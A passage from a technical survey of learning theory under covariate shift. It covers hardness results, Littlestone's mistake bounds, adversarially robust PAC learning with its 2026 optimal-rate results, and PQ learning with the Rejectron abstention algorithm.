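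This dilemma does not arise in the realizable case, because a consistent classifier fits every training example regardless of the weights. For the same reason, reweighting does not rule out classifiers that fit the training set but fail on Q.

In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) cite the 2010 result as the obstacle that led researchers to let classifiers abstain. They also say that error bounds in terms of λ are standard and necessary.

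### What unlabelled test inputs can do

The 2010 constructions rely on test inputs that P never or almost never produces. Ben-David and Urner (2012) gave a result that is harder to dismiss. They showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even when P covers everything that Q does, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

Their problem starts with a finite set of N inputs, split at random into two equal halves, one labelled positive and the other negative. P is uniform on all N inputs and Q is uniform on one of the halves, so Λ = 2. The learner knows that all test inputs have the same label and only has to find out which, so a single labelled test example would be enough.

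The learner has labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q. It can connect the two only if some input occurs in both samples. By the birthday paradox, the chance of any repetition is small until the samples contain around √N inputs between them. Without a repetition, the learner has no way of knowing which half the test inputs belong to. In Urner's statement of the theorem, no learner can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, for ε + δ up to 1/4, if the two samples together contain fewer than

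√(N ln 2) − 1

inputs. For a million possible inputs that is about 830, and for a trillion about 830,000.

This is consistent with the density-ratio bound, which says that for Λ = 2 the error at most doubles. That bound is useful only if the learner can reach a low error under P. Here the small class, which contains just "always positive" and "always negative", fits the test inputs but not the training inputs. Both of its classifiers have an error of 50% under P, so the bound guarantees only that their error under Q is at most 100%. If the learner is instead given a class of small VC dimension that contains the rule for all inputs, it needs no data from Q.

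Unlabelled test inputs help here because they show which training examples to ignore. Suppose the learner discards every training example whose input does not appear in the test sample. The rest come from Q's half and have the right label. With a million possible inputs and a million unlabelled test inputs, the test sample covers about 86% of Q's half, so ten labelled examples include a usable one more than 99% of the time.

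Urner extends the method to points in a cube with k coordinates. The learner divides the cube into small boxes, discards training examples in boxes that contain no test input, and returns a classifier from C that fits the rest. For this to work, C must contain a classifier that has zero error under Q, and neither that classifier nor the target may change its label within any box with positive probability under Q. The relevant regions must also have a probability under P that is at least a fixed fraction of their probability under Q. The number of labelled examples then depends on d and ε much as in ordinary learning. The number of unlabelled examples depends on the number of boxes, which is about 10¹⁵ for ten coordinates and a margin of 0.1.

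Unlabelled test inputs can also be necessary when the learner must return a member of C and no member is perfect. The learner then has to choose where to make its mistakes, and the best choice depends on which inputs are likely under Q. But unlabelled inputs cannot supply labels for a region that has probability zero under P. For that the learner needs labels from Q. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues, 2010) studies how to combine a small number of these labels with a large training set from P.

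### Littlestone's online model

In 1988 Nick Littlestone introduced a model in which test inputs may be arbitrary. There is no separate training set. In each round an adversary presents an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary then reveals the correct label. All the revealed labels must agree with some target in C. The learner tries to make as few mistakes as possible over the whole sequence.

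The adversary gains nothing by repeating an input the learner got wrong, because the learner sees the correct label after each guess. In the running example, a learner can predict "negative" for every input it has not yet seen labeled positive. Each mistake then reveals one of the target's marks. The target has at most ten, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes, even if the sequence goes on forever and the adversary knows the learner's method.

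Thresholds, which have d = 1, are much harder. The adversary starts with the input 1/2. If the learner predicts "positive", the adversary reveals "negative", which means that the cut-off is at most 1/2, and presents 1/4 next. If the learner predicts "negative", the adversary reveals "positive" and presents 3/4. It keeps choosing the midpoint of the interval that may still contain the cut-off. Each answer halves the interval but never empties it, so the learner makes a mistake in every round while some threshold always agrees with all the labels so far.

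The bound fails even if the learner randomizes its predictions. Suppose the adversary draws the cut-off uniformly between 0 and 1 in advance and presents the midpoints that a binary search for it would visit. Each label is then equally likely to be either value given all the earlier ones, so any learner gets half of the rounds wrong on average.

The learner makes so many mistakes because of the order of the inputs. Shuffling 10,000 inputs from such a binary search before presenting them makes them exchangeable, so the one-inclusion method errs in round t with probability at most d/t. For d = 1, these probabilities add up to fewer than ten mistakes on average, compared with 5,000 in the original order.

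The Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes an adversary can force. It is defined using binary trees in which every path from the root to the bottom has the same length. Each branching point has an input, and its two branches correspond to the negative and positive labels, so the next input can depend on the labels so far. C shatters a tree if, for every path, some classifier in C produces all the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension of C is the largest number of levels of inputs in a tree that C shatters, or infinity if there is no largest number.

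If every branching point on the same level has the same input, shattering the tree is the same as shattering a set in the ordinary sense, so the Littlestone dimension is at least d. For the class in the running example, both are 10. For thresholds on the real line, d is 1 but the Littlestone dimension is infinite, because the binary search above is a shattered tree of unlimited depth.

Littlestone proved that his dimension L is the smallest mistake bound that a deterministic learner can guarantee. The adversary can force L mistakes by walking down a shattered tree and always contradicting the learner. To make at most L mistakes, the learner keeps a list of the classifiers that agree with all labels so far. For each new input, it splits the list into those that say "positive" and those that say "negative", and predicts the label of the part with the larger Littlestone dimension. The two parts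 cannot both have the same dimension as the whole list, because joining their shattered trees under the new input would then give a deeper tree than the list's dimension allows. So when the learner makes a mistake, the part that remains has a dimension at least 1 lower than the whole list had.

Thresholds on 64-bit numbers have a Littlestone dimension of only 64, because binary search ends after 64 steps. That is still 64 times their VC dimension, but the learner eventually stops making mistakes. Intervals on the real line, like thresholds there, have an infinite Littlestone dimension, and Goldwasser and colleagues cite them as a basic class that is impossible to learn in this setting.

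A finite Littlestone dimension helps only a learner that receives the correct label after each prediction. A learner that cannot change its classifier after training and never sees a label from Q can still make the same mistake repeatedly.

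## 2013 to 2026: adversaries limited to small changes of the input

Most research on attacks against trained classifiers gives the adversary much less freedom than Littlestone did. According to Gourdeau, this research took off with two papers in 2013. Szegedy and colleagues altered a photograph of a school bus so slightly that it still looked the same, but an image classifier labeled it an ostrich. They called such inputs adversarial examples. Biggio and colleagues independently observed the same phenomenon and distinguished evasion attacks, which alter inputs after training, from poisoning attacks, which alter the training data.

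In an evasion attack, the test point starts as a draw x from P. The adversary, who knows the classifier, then replaces x with any input z from a permitted set U(x). For images, U(x) usually contains every image whose colour values each differ from those of x by at most a small amount r. The function U is called a perturbation map.

### Robust error

A classifier makes a robust mistake on x if any permitted change leads it to a wrong label. Its robust error is the probability of this:

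rob_P(h) = Pr[h(z) ≠ f(x) for at least one z in U(x)], for a random input x from P.

If U(x) contains only x itself, this is the ordinary error rate.

The inputs in the running example can be numbered from 1 to 2,000, with P uniform and every true label negative. A classifier with ten well-separated marks has an ordinary error of 0.5%. If the adversary can move an input by up to five places, it can reach each mark from 11 inputs, so the robust error is 110/2,000 = 5.5%. If it can move an input by up to 100 places and the ten marks are spaced 200 apart, it can reach a mark from every input, and the robust error is 100%.

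The ordinary error can even be zero. Let P be uniform on the ten inputs 100, 300, …, 1,900, and let the classifier mark 101, 301, …, 1,901. It is right on every input that P produces, but adding 1 to any of these inputs gives one that it gets wrong. A learner that checks only the training examples will never detect these mistakes.

The definition compares h(z) with f(x), the label of the original input. This makes sense as long as no permitted change alters the true label, but near a boundary some changes do. If the target is a threshold between 1,000 and 1,001 and the adversary can move inputs by five places, ten inputs can cross the threshold, and the target itself has a robust error of 0.5%. Having f in C is therefore not enough for the robust version of the realizable case, which requires some classifier in C to have robust error zero.

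Gourdeau studies the alternative definition, which compares h(z) with f(z), and proves that under it no non-trivial class is robustly learnable for every P, even if the adversary can change only one yes/no feature. Suppose two classifiers in C agree on one input and disagree on another. If we turn the first input into the second by changing one feature at a time, some step must go from an input x where they agree to an input z where they disagree. If P always produces x, the learner cannot tell from the training data which of the two is the target, and the adversary moves every test point to z. The results below use the first definition.

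### When robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues asked in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) whether a training set large enough for low ordinary error is also large enough for low robust error. In their main model, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is the label times a fixed vector θ, plus normally distributed noise in each of k coordinates. The coordinates of θ are around 1 in size and the noise is of order k^(1/4), so any single coordinate predicts the label poorly.

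All the coordinates together predict the label well. A single training example, multiplied by its label, can serve as the weights of a halfspace. The weak signals in the k coordinates add up to about k, which outweighs the noise in the sum, so with high probability this classifier has an ordinary error of at most 1%.

The adversary can shift every coordinate by r in whichever direction hurts, which lowers the sum by r times the total size of the weights. With one example the weights are mostly noise of order k^(1/4), so the loss is of order r · k^(5/4), and for large k this exceeds the signal of k. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n. The signal therefore wins once n is of order

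r²√k.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough for a robust error of 1% when r is at most 1/4 and large enough that one example does not suffice. They also prove that with fewer than order r²√k/ln k examples, every learner has an expected robust error of nearly 1/2 or more. A classifier that ignores its input does about as well. The proof uses one fixed shift for each label, so the adversary does not need to see the classifier.

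The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on P. In a second model, all coordinates are +1 or −1. Halfspaces again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any shift smaller than 1, so it needs no extra data. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness had been easier to achieve on handwritten digits, whose pixels are almost all black or white.

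They also trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, using adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to the training images and trains on the changed images. The network classified every training image correctly, even with the adversary's changes. On test images, its ordinary accuracy was about 87%, but its robust accuracy was only 47%, which was the best published figure at the time.

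### A class of VC dimension 1 that defeats robust ERM

The Gaussian result covers one family of distributions. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) asked whether finite VC dimension is enough for a low robust error under every P. The natural learner is robust ERM, which returns a member of C with the fewest robust mistakes on the training set. Adversarial training is an attempt to approximate it. Montasser and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension 1 on which robust ERM fails, as does every other learner that must return a member of C.

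For n = 10,000, take 30,000 base points whose permitted sets don't overlap. For every choice of 10,000 base points, C contains one classifier that labels one input near each chosen point negative and everything else positive. No two classifiers share any of these negative inputs. Every classifier in C gives the same label to two inputs from the same classifier's negative set, and no classifier labels two inputs from different classifiers' negative sets both negative, so C cannot shatter two inputs.

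Let P be uniform on 20,000 randomly chosen base points, all labeled positive. Every classifier in C has an ordinary error of zero. The one whose exceptions lie near the other 10,000 base points also has a robust error of zero, but the learner has to find it. After 10,000 examples, the learner has seen about 7,900 of the 20,000 points, and robust ERM chooses a classifier with no exceptions near those. The learner cannot distinguish among the remaining 22,100 base points, of which 12,100 have positive probability under P. On average, about 5,500 of the 10,000 exceptions lie near those 12,100 points, so the robust error is about 27%.

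The learner would succeed on this class with more data, but for every n there is a larger version for which n examples are not enough. Montasser and colleagues combine all the versions into a single class C that still has VC dimension 1, yet no learner restricted to C can learn it robustly, however many examples it gets.

The swap in the 1989 proof still works. The adversary alters the test input only after the draw from P, so the original training and test inputs, with their permitted sets, remain exchangeable. The step that counts labellings fails, because the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits how many ways C can label a pool of inputs, but whether a classifier makes a robust mistake on x depends on its labels throughout U(x). In the example, all the classifiers label the base points identically, but no two have the same set of robust mistakes. The union bound then has far too many terms to be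 useful.

A learner that may output a classifier outside C can label everything positive. A majority vote among any three different classifiers in C also labels everything positive, because no two of them label the same point negative. Montasser and colleagues proved that voting can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension under every perturbation map. Their learner uses boosting, which trains classifiers one after another and gives more weight to examples that the earlier ones got wrong.

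Montasser and colleagues bounded the robust error by a quantity of order d · d*/n, up to logarithms. The dual VC dimension d* is the largest number of classifiers in C for which every combination of labels occurs at some input. In the running example it is 4, since four classifiers need eight marks each to produce all sixteen combinations, and five would need sixteen each, which is too many. For halfspaces d* is of order d, but for some classes it is as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. With d = 10 this is 2,047, so d · d* is about 20,000 and the bound is useless at n = 10,000. Montasser and colleagues left open whether the exponential dependence on d was necessary.

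### The theorem of September 2026

It is not necessary. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved the following. Let C have finite VC dimension d, and let U be any perturbation map, which the learner knows. Then there is a learner, not restricted to C, such that for every distribution of labelled examples, every n ≥ 1 and every δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

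rob_P(h) ≤ τ_U + K · (√(τ_U · (d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n).

Here h is the classifier that the learner returns, τ_U is the lowest robust error in C, and K is a constant that depends on none of the other quantities. The permitted sets can have any shape or size, subject only to technical conditions that give the events in the proof well-defined probabilities. The theorem covers the agnostic case, including random labels. In the robustly realizable case τ_U is zero, and the bound becomes

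order (d + ln(1/δ))/n,

the same as the best possible rate without an adversary. Nothing better is possible for all perturbation maps, because U(x) may contain only x.

Montasser (2026) published the realizable rate slightly before Hanneke and Shaeiri, with a different proof, in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*. His agnostic bound has a logarithmic factor that theirs lacks.

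Both learners are versions of bagging. Montasser explains why voting helps by changing when the adversary chooses z. If the adversary chooses z after the learner has trained one classifier, then in the class with the private exceptions it keeps fooling that classifier however large n is. If it must choose z before the training set is drawn, the largest fraction of the possible classifiers it can fool is, on average over x, only of order d/n, up to logarithms. To fool a majority vote, the adversary needs a single z at which half the voters are wrong.

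Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, binomial bagging, decides by coin toss whether to keep each training example and runs robust ERM on the examples kept. It repeats this and takes a vote among the resulting predictors. The exact form runs robust ERM once on each of the 2ⁿ subsets of the training set.

The proof for the realizable case is a leave-one-out argument. Take any m examples on which some classifier in C makes no robust mistakes. Delete each example in turn and predict its label using the vote trained on the others. The claim is that the vote makes at most 60d robust mistakes over the m deletions. Let q be the number of these mistakes, and for each one fix a changed input z that the vote gets wrong.

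For each of these q examples, at least half of the subsets that omit it give a classifier that is wrong at its z. Half of all subsets omit it, so at least a quarter of all subsets give a classifier that is wrong there. The classifier from a random subset is therefore, on average, wrong at q/4 or more of the chosen inputs. So at least one subset in sixteen gives a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more of them.

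The chosen inputs are now fixed, so the Sauer–Shelah lemma applies to them. For q > d, classifiers in C can label them in at most (eq/d)^d ways. Some single pattern with at least q/5 mistakes must therefore come from at least a fraction 1/(16 · (eq/d)^d) of all subsets. But robust ERM is correct on every permitted change of an example it was trained on. All the subsets that produce this pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets do. Combining the two gives

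2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (eq/d)^d,

which is false once q reaches 60d, because the left-hand side is exponential in q and the right-hand side grows only like a power of q.

A deleted example is exchangeable with the others, so the expected robust error after n examples is at most 60d/(n + 1). In the running example this is 6%, compared with 0.1% for the one-inclusion method without an adversary. To get a high-probability bound, the learner takes a majority over votes trained on increasingly long initial stretches of the data, the same fix as for the one-inclusion method. In the agnostic case, it averages the shares of positive votes over a range of initial stretches and uses held-out examples to choose the cut-off, instead of fixing it at one half.

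Training 2ⁿ classifiers is infeasible, but a random selection of subsets is enough. Montasser's learner needs order d* + ln(1/δ) runs of robust ERM, so the dual VC dimension d* still affects the amount of computation, though no longer the amount of data. He also proved that for some classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1, any learner that has access to C only through robust ERM can fail if it uses fewer than d* runs, however many examples it has. With d = 10, such a learner needs at least 2,047 runs to guarantee success, while three are enough without an adversary.

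The theorem is consistent with the Gaussian result of 2018. Halfspaces through the origin have d = k, so a guarantee for every P needs at least order k examples, with or without an adversary. In the Gaussian model, one example is enough for a low ordinary error, and order √k examples are enough for a low robust error. Requiring robustness increases the number of examples needed in the worst case over P by at most a constant factor, but it can increase the number needed for a particular P by much more.

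### Accuracy on image benchmarks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the adversary may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The most robust of the 98 models listed for this test classifies 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly, and 75.28% under attack. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on unaltered images. Much of this difference remains when the architecture is the same. Where a direct comparison is possible, the robust CIFAR-10 models are on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate.

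Robust accuracy is lower on ImageNet, a larger collection with many more categories, even against smaller changes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that one of the RobustBench networks, on a sample of 1,000 images, had an accuracy of 75.0% on the unaltered images and 53.6% under attack with changes of up to 4 steps.

The accuracies measured under attack are upper limits on robust accuracy for the images tested, because a stronger attack might find harmful changes that AutoAttack misses. The 2026 theorem does not predict or explain these accuracies, because a bound of order d/n gives no useful limit on the error of networks that can fit arbitrary labels.

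### Test points far from anything in P

A low robust error limits the error under Q only if Q could arise by drawing inputs from P and moving each within its permitted set, without changing the true label. Suppose P is uniform on the inputs 1 to 1,000 and the adversary can move each input by up to five. A classifier that mislabels the input 1,500 can have a robust error of zero, because the adversary cannot move any input from P that far. If Q consists of that input alone, the error under Q is 100%.

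If U(x) contains all inputs, so that it covers every Q, the theorem still holds but no longer guarantees anything useful. Any classifier that uses both labels has a robust error of 100%, because the adversary can always move to an input that the classifier gives the wrong label. The best classifier is therefore always a constant one, as Montasser and colleagues noted in 2019. If 30% of the inputs from P are positive, the lowest possible robust error is 30%, which a learner achieves by labelling everything negative. That classifier is always wrong on a Q that contains only positive inputs.

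## 2020: abstention and the slower rate √(d/n)

In 2020 Goldwasser and colleagues let the learner abstain on some inputs and gave it the unlabelled test inputs before it had to decide which ones to reject. With both changes, every class of finite VC dimension becomes learnable for arbitrary P and Q, but at the slower rate √(d/n) instead of d/n, up to logarithmic factors.

Classifiers with a reject option go back to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, but nearly all later theory assumed P = Q. In 1988, Rivest and Sloan also required zero test errors, but Kivinen showed two years later that meeting this requirement can take exponentially many examples, even for rectangles under a uniform distribution.

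### Why the learner needs both changes

A learner that cannot abstain must guess wherever the training data do not determine the labels, as in the earlier examples where Q lies outside the support of P.

Goldwasser and colleagues use intervals on the line to explain why the learner also needs the test inputs. Suppose first that the training set contains some positive examples. The target's end points then lie in the two gaps between the outermost positive examples and their nearest negative neighbours, so a learner that rejects inputs in both gaps makes no errors under any Q. With P uniform between 0 and 1 and n = 10,000, the gaps have a combined length of about 4/n, so the learner rejects only about 0.04% of inputs drawn from P.

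Suppose that all the training labels are negative. The target could be a short interval inside any of the gaps between neighbouring training inputs, and a learner that rejects every gap rejects almost everything. Without the test inputs, the learner cannot keep both its rejection rate and its error low. For example, suppose that a point is drawn from P, that Q consists of that point alone, and that a coin toss decides whether the target is a tiny interval around the point or lies far away. The training labels are almost certainly all negative in both cases. A learner that rejects 10% of inputs under P classifies the point 90% of the time and is wrong in half of those cases, so its expected error under Q is 45%.

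If the learner can see the test inputs, it can reject every gap that contains more than k of them and label everything else negative. The target lies within a single gap, so the learner makes at most k mistakes on the test set. With n = 10,000 and k = 100, the error is at most 1%. At most 99 gaps can contain more than 100 of the 10,000 test inputs. If Q does not depend on the training set, the gap around a given point is about 2/n long on average, so 99 such gaps make up about 2% of P. An adversary who knows the training inputs could instead fill the 99 widest gaps, which make up about 5.6%.

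The square root already appears in this example. The error is k/n, while the rejected share of P is of order 1/k, up to a logarithm. Lowering k reduces the errors and raises the rejections by roughly the same factor. The two balance at k = √n, where both are of order 1/√n, again up to a logarithm.

### PQ learning

A selective classifier consists of an ordinary classifier h and a set S of inputs that it accepts. It returns h(x) if x is in S and abstains otherwise. Its rejection rate under P and its error rate under Q are

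rej_P(S) = Pr[x ∉ S], for a random input x from P,

er_Q(h, S) = Pr[x ∈ S and h(x) ≠ f(x)], for a random input x from Q.

In PQ learning, the learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. For every P, every Q and every target f in C, it must return h and S such that

rej_P(S) + er_Q(h, S) ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The full definition also requires that the learner run in polynomial time and that n grow at most polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

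Either rate is easy to keep at zero if the other is ignored, since a learner can reject everything to avoid errors or accept everything to avoid rejections. The test inputs come from Q, but rejections are counted under P. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains that no learner can keep the rejection rate under Q low in general, because P and Q may be very different. If Q lies entirely where the training data do not determine the labels, the learner should reject every test input. Counting rejections under P still rules out a learner that rejects everything.

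A low rejection rate under P does limit rejections under Q to the extent that the two distributions overlap. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

rej_Q(S) ≤ rej_P(S) + TV(P, Q),

where TV is the total variation distance. They also show that inputs which are at most Λ times as likely under Q as under P contribute at most Λ · rej_P(S) to the rejections under Q. The second bound can be much tighter. In one of their examples, a classifier learns from 100 species of mushroom which ones are edible, and the test set contains ten species, nine of them familiar and one new. The total variation distance is 0.91, so the first bound allows the classifier to reject 91% of test inputs even if it rejects nothing under P. By the second bound, it can then reject only the new species, which makes up 10% of Q.

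er_Q(h, S) is the share of all test inputs, including rejected ones, that the classifier labels wrongly. If the classifier rejects 95% of Q and has an error rate of 5%, every label it gives may be wrong.

### Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues call their algorithm Rejectron. In the realizable case it works as follows:

1. Fit a consistent classifier h to the training data by ERM, and start with S containing every input.
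2. Among the classifiers in C that agree with h on all training inputs, find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most test inputs in S.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the n test inputs, remove from S every input on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop and return h and S.

Rejectron rejects these inputs because c and h both fit the training data, so we can't tell from the data which is right where they disagree. A learner could reject every input on which any two consistent classifiers disagree, but when learning intervals from only negative examples, it would reject nearly everything. Rejectron instead rejects a region of disagreement only if it contains many test inputs.

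One call to ERM on an artificial data set carries out step 2, even though the class is enormous. The data set contains n + 1 copies of each training input, labelled as h labels it, and one copy of each test input still in S, with the opposite of h's label. A classifier that disagrees with h on even one training input makes at least n + 1 mistakes there, more than it could avoid by disagreeing with h on all n test inputs. ERM therefore returns a classifier that agrees with h on the training data and disagrees with it on as many of the test inputs in S as possible.

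In the running example, the target labels all 2,000 inputs negative, and h wrongly marks ten inputs that do not appear in the training set. An adversary fills the test set with copies of those ten. The classifier with no marks agrees with h on the training data and disagrees with it on every test input, so Rejectron rejects all ten inputs in its first round and stops because no test inputs remain. It rejects 100% of Q but only 0.5% of P, and it makes no errors. ERM might break ties in favour of a classifier that marks other unseen inputs, and Rejectron would then reject those too. But it never rejects a training input, and unseen inputs make up only about 0.67% of P on average.

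### Why the errors and rejections stay low

The error bound follows from Rejectron's stopping rule. The target f is in C and agrees with h on the training data, so f is a candidate in every round. When Rejectron stops, no candidate, including f, disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs within S. Since h is wrong exactly where it disagrees with f, its error on the test set is at most ε. This holds with certainty for any test inputs.

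Each round before the last removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs from S, so there are fewer than 1/ε such rounds. This limits how complicated the rejected region can be. The region depends only on h and the T classifiers found in step 2, where T is the number of rounds that reject something. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, each of these T + 1 classifiers can label a pool of 2n inputs in at most about (2n)^d ways, so there are at most (2n)^(d(T+1)) rejection patterns on the pool.

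Rejectron rejects no training input. The question is then how much of P a region can contain if it contains none of n random draws from P, and the proof of 1989 answers exactly this. The ghost sample also comes from P, so the two samples are exchangeable and the swap is valid. With d(T + 1) in place of d, the proof gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

rej_P(S) ≤ (2/n) · (d(T + 1) log₂(2n) + log₂(2/δ)).

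Since T + 1 is at most 2/ε, this is of order d/(nε), up to the logarithm.

The argument uses draws from P only to limit rejections under P. It never compares a sample from P with a sample from Q, the step that fails in the classical proof. To extend the error bound from the n test inputs to future inputs from Q, it similarly compares two samples from Q, which doubles ε.

The errors are thus of order ε and the rejections of order d/(nε). Setting the two equal gives ε² = d/n, or

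ε = √(d/n).

Someone who cares more about errors than rejections, or the reverse, can choose a different ε. With d = 10, a million examples and δ = 5%, taking ε = 10% guarantees an error under Q of at most 20% and a rejection rate under P of at most about 0.84%, each with probability at least 95%.

### What the bound gives in numbers

With ε set to balance the two rates, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

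er_Q(h, S) ≤ 2ε* and rej_P(S) ≤ ε*, where ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For d = 10 and δ = 5%, the bounds are as follows.

| Number of examples n | √(d/n) | Error under Q at most | Rejections under P at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 57% | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

At n = 10,000, the error bound for arbitrary Q is worse than tossing a coin for every test input, which gives an expected error of 50% under any Q without rejecting any inputs. When P = Q, the classical 1989 bound guarantees an error of at most 2.6% at the same sample size. Lowering the bound for arbitrary Q to 2.6% requires about eight million labelled examples and as many test inputs.

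The proof is not tight. With ε* at 29%, Rejectron completes at most three rounds of rejection, and the earlier formula with T = 3 limits rejections to about 12%. In the running example, rejections average below 1%. The √(d/n) rate, however, does not come from looseness in the proof.

### Why the rate is the square root of d/n

Suppose for a moment that the learner knew P and Q exactly. A natural rule would be to accept an input x only if Q(x) ≤ P(x)/ε. Every rejected input then has P(x) < εQ(x), and adding these up gives a rejection rate under P below ε. On the accepted inputs, errors are at most 1/ε times as frequent under Q as under P, so

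er_Q(h, S) ≤ er_P(h)/ε.

If h has the classical error of d/n under P, the bound is d/(nε), and balancing it against ε again gives √(d/n). *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the same calculation to explain a more recent algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a learner cannot follow the rule directly, because estimating where Q exceeds P/ε can require a number of samples that grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. Rejectron achieves the same trade-off without estimating either distribution.

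An example shows why no learner can do better for every class. P gives probability 1/n to each of k = √(dn) inputs, and the rest of P is on other inputs, which are all negative. Q is uniform on the k inputs, and the target labels d of them, chosen at random, as positive. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, k is about 316, and the k inputs together have a probability of 3.2% under P.

Consider one of these inputs that does not appear in the training set. It is positive with probability of about d/k. The learner has three options:

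- Rejecting the input adds 1/n to the rejection rate under P.
- Labelling it negative adds, on average, (d/k) · (1/k) = d/k² = 1/n to the error under Q.
- Labelling it positive adds almost 1/k, which is far more.

Rejecting and guessing "negative" therefore lead to the same loss. About 37% of the k inputs are unseen, so the total loss is about 0.37 · k/n = 0.37 · √(d/n), or 1.2%. The actual loss is closer to 1%, because the learner can count the marks it has seen and adjust its choice.

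If there were fewer than k inputs, the learner would lose less by rejecting them all. If there were more, each would have less probability under Q, and the learner would lose less by labelling them all negative. The adversary does best with an intermediate number, where Q gives these inputs √(n/d) times as much probability as P does, or about 32 times in the example.

The published proof follows the same plan with numbers that make it easier to control the chances involved. P is uniform on 8n inputs, and Q is uniform on √(8dn) of them. Each input appears in the training set with probability at most 1/8, so by Markov's inequality at least half of Q's inputs and at least half of the marks are unseen with probability at least 1/2. In that case, rejecting the unseen inputs and labelling them negative each cost at least √(d/(32n)). The expected total of errors and rejections is therefore at least

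(1/2) · √(d/(32n)),

for every learner and every n ≥ 2d. With d = 10 and n = 10,000 this is 0.28%, about 300 times less than the sum of the two upper bounds. The two theorems together fix the rate up to logarithms but say little about the constants.

P and Q do not depend on the target in this construction, so knowing both completely, or having unlimited unlabelled test inputs, would not help the learner. A separate construction shows that having too few test inputs is also a problem. With m test inputs, the adversary can mix about √(dm) unseen negatives with d/2 unseen positives and repeat each equally often, so the learner cannot tell them apart. To guarantee a total of ε on a test set chosen by an adversary, the learner therefore needs order d/ε² labelled examples and order d/ε² test inputs.

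The lower bound holds only for some classes. For thresholds on the line, a learner can reject only the inputs between the largest positive and the smallest negative training input. It then makes no errors under any Q, and its rejection rate under P is of order 1/n.

### The other square root

The rate √(d/n) also appears in the agnostic case with P = Q, where no classifier in C is perfect, but there sampling noise causes it. *Noise in Classification* (2020) derives the agnostic sample size of order d/ε² by requiring every classifier's observed error rate to be within ε of its true error rate.

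In the lower bound for PQ learning, the target belongs to C and every label is correct. The learner fails because it cannot tell which of the inputs that are rare under P are positive, and those inputs are common under Q.

The square-root term in the agnostic bound of Mathiasen and colleagues disappears when a perfect classifier exists, meaning that τ, the lowest error rate in C, is zero. The rate for PQ learning is √(d/n) even then.

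If no classifier is perfect, more data also helps less in PQ learning than in ordinary agnostic learning, where the learner's error approaches τ as n grows. With arbitrary test distributions, the error may stay far above the best error in the class no matter how much data the learner has.

### When the best classifier has error η

Any result for this case requires an assumption that connects the training labels with the test labels. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that a single classifier f in C has an error rate of at most η under both the training and test distributions, and that the learner knows η. They prove that no learner can then guarantee a total of errors and rejections below √(η/8).

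For η = 1%, the construction uses 14 inputs, each with probability 0.5% under the training distribution P and always labelled negative. The rest of P lies on one other input. Under the test distribution Q, the 14 inputs are equally likely, and one of them, chosen at random, is positive. The classifier that labels only this input positive makes no errors under Q and has an error rate of 0.5% under P, so the assumption holds. The learner cannot identify this input, even with infinitely many training examples. Rejecting all 14 means abstaining on 7% of P, and labelling them all negative gives an error rate of 1/14, or 7.1%, under Q. The general bound of √(η/8) is 3.5% here.

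Lowering the weight on the training data brings Rejectron within a constant factor of this limit. A weight of n + 1 rules out any candidate that disagrees with h on even one training input. But when f makes training errors, f and h may disagree on a fraction of about 2η of the training set, and the error bound depends on f scoring well as a candidate. With a weight of Λ, the error rate is of order Λη and the rejection rate is of order 1/Λ. The best choice is Λ of order 1/√η, which makes both rates of order √η.

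The constants are again large. For η = 1% and unlimited data, the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 30% and a rejection rate of at most 57%. With P = Q, the error of ordinary agnostic learning would approach 1% with no rejections. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that PQ learning may be especially hard in applications where machine learning does not already achieve low error.

Later work has kept the same trade-off. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a learner with a rejection rate of order r and an error of order λ/r, for any chosen r. Here λ measures how well one classifier can fit both the training and the test labels. Setting r = √λ makes the rejection rate and the error both of order √λ. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) calls it unclear whether tighter error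 guarantees are possible for PQ learning with respect to one particular training distribution.

Random label noise is less of an obstacle. Suppose each training label is flipped with a probability that may vary between inputs but stays below some bound under 1/2. The learner can use a second, much larger training set to correct the labels of the first, then run Rejectron with the original guarantee. The second set needs on the order of dn²/δ² examples, and more if the noise is close to 1/2. For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, that is about 400 billion examples, so the result is only of theoretical interest.

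### When the adversary sees h

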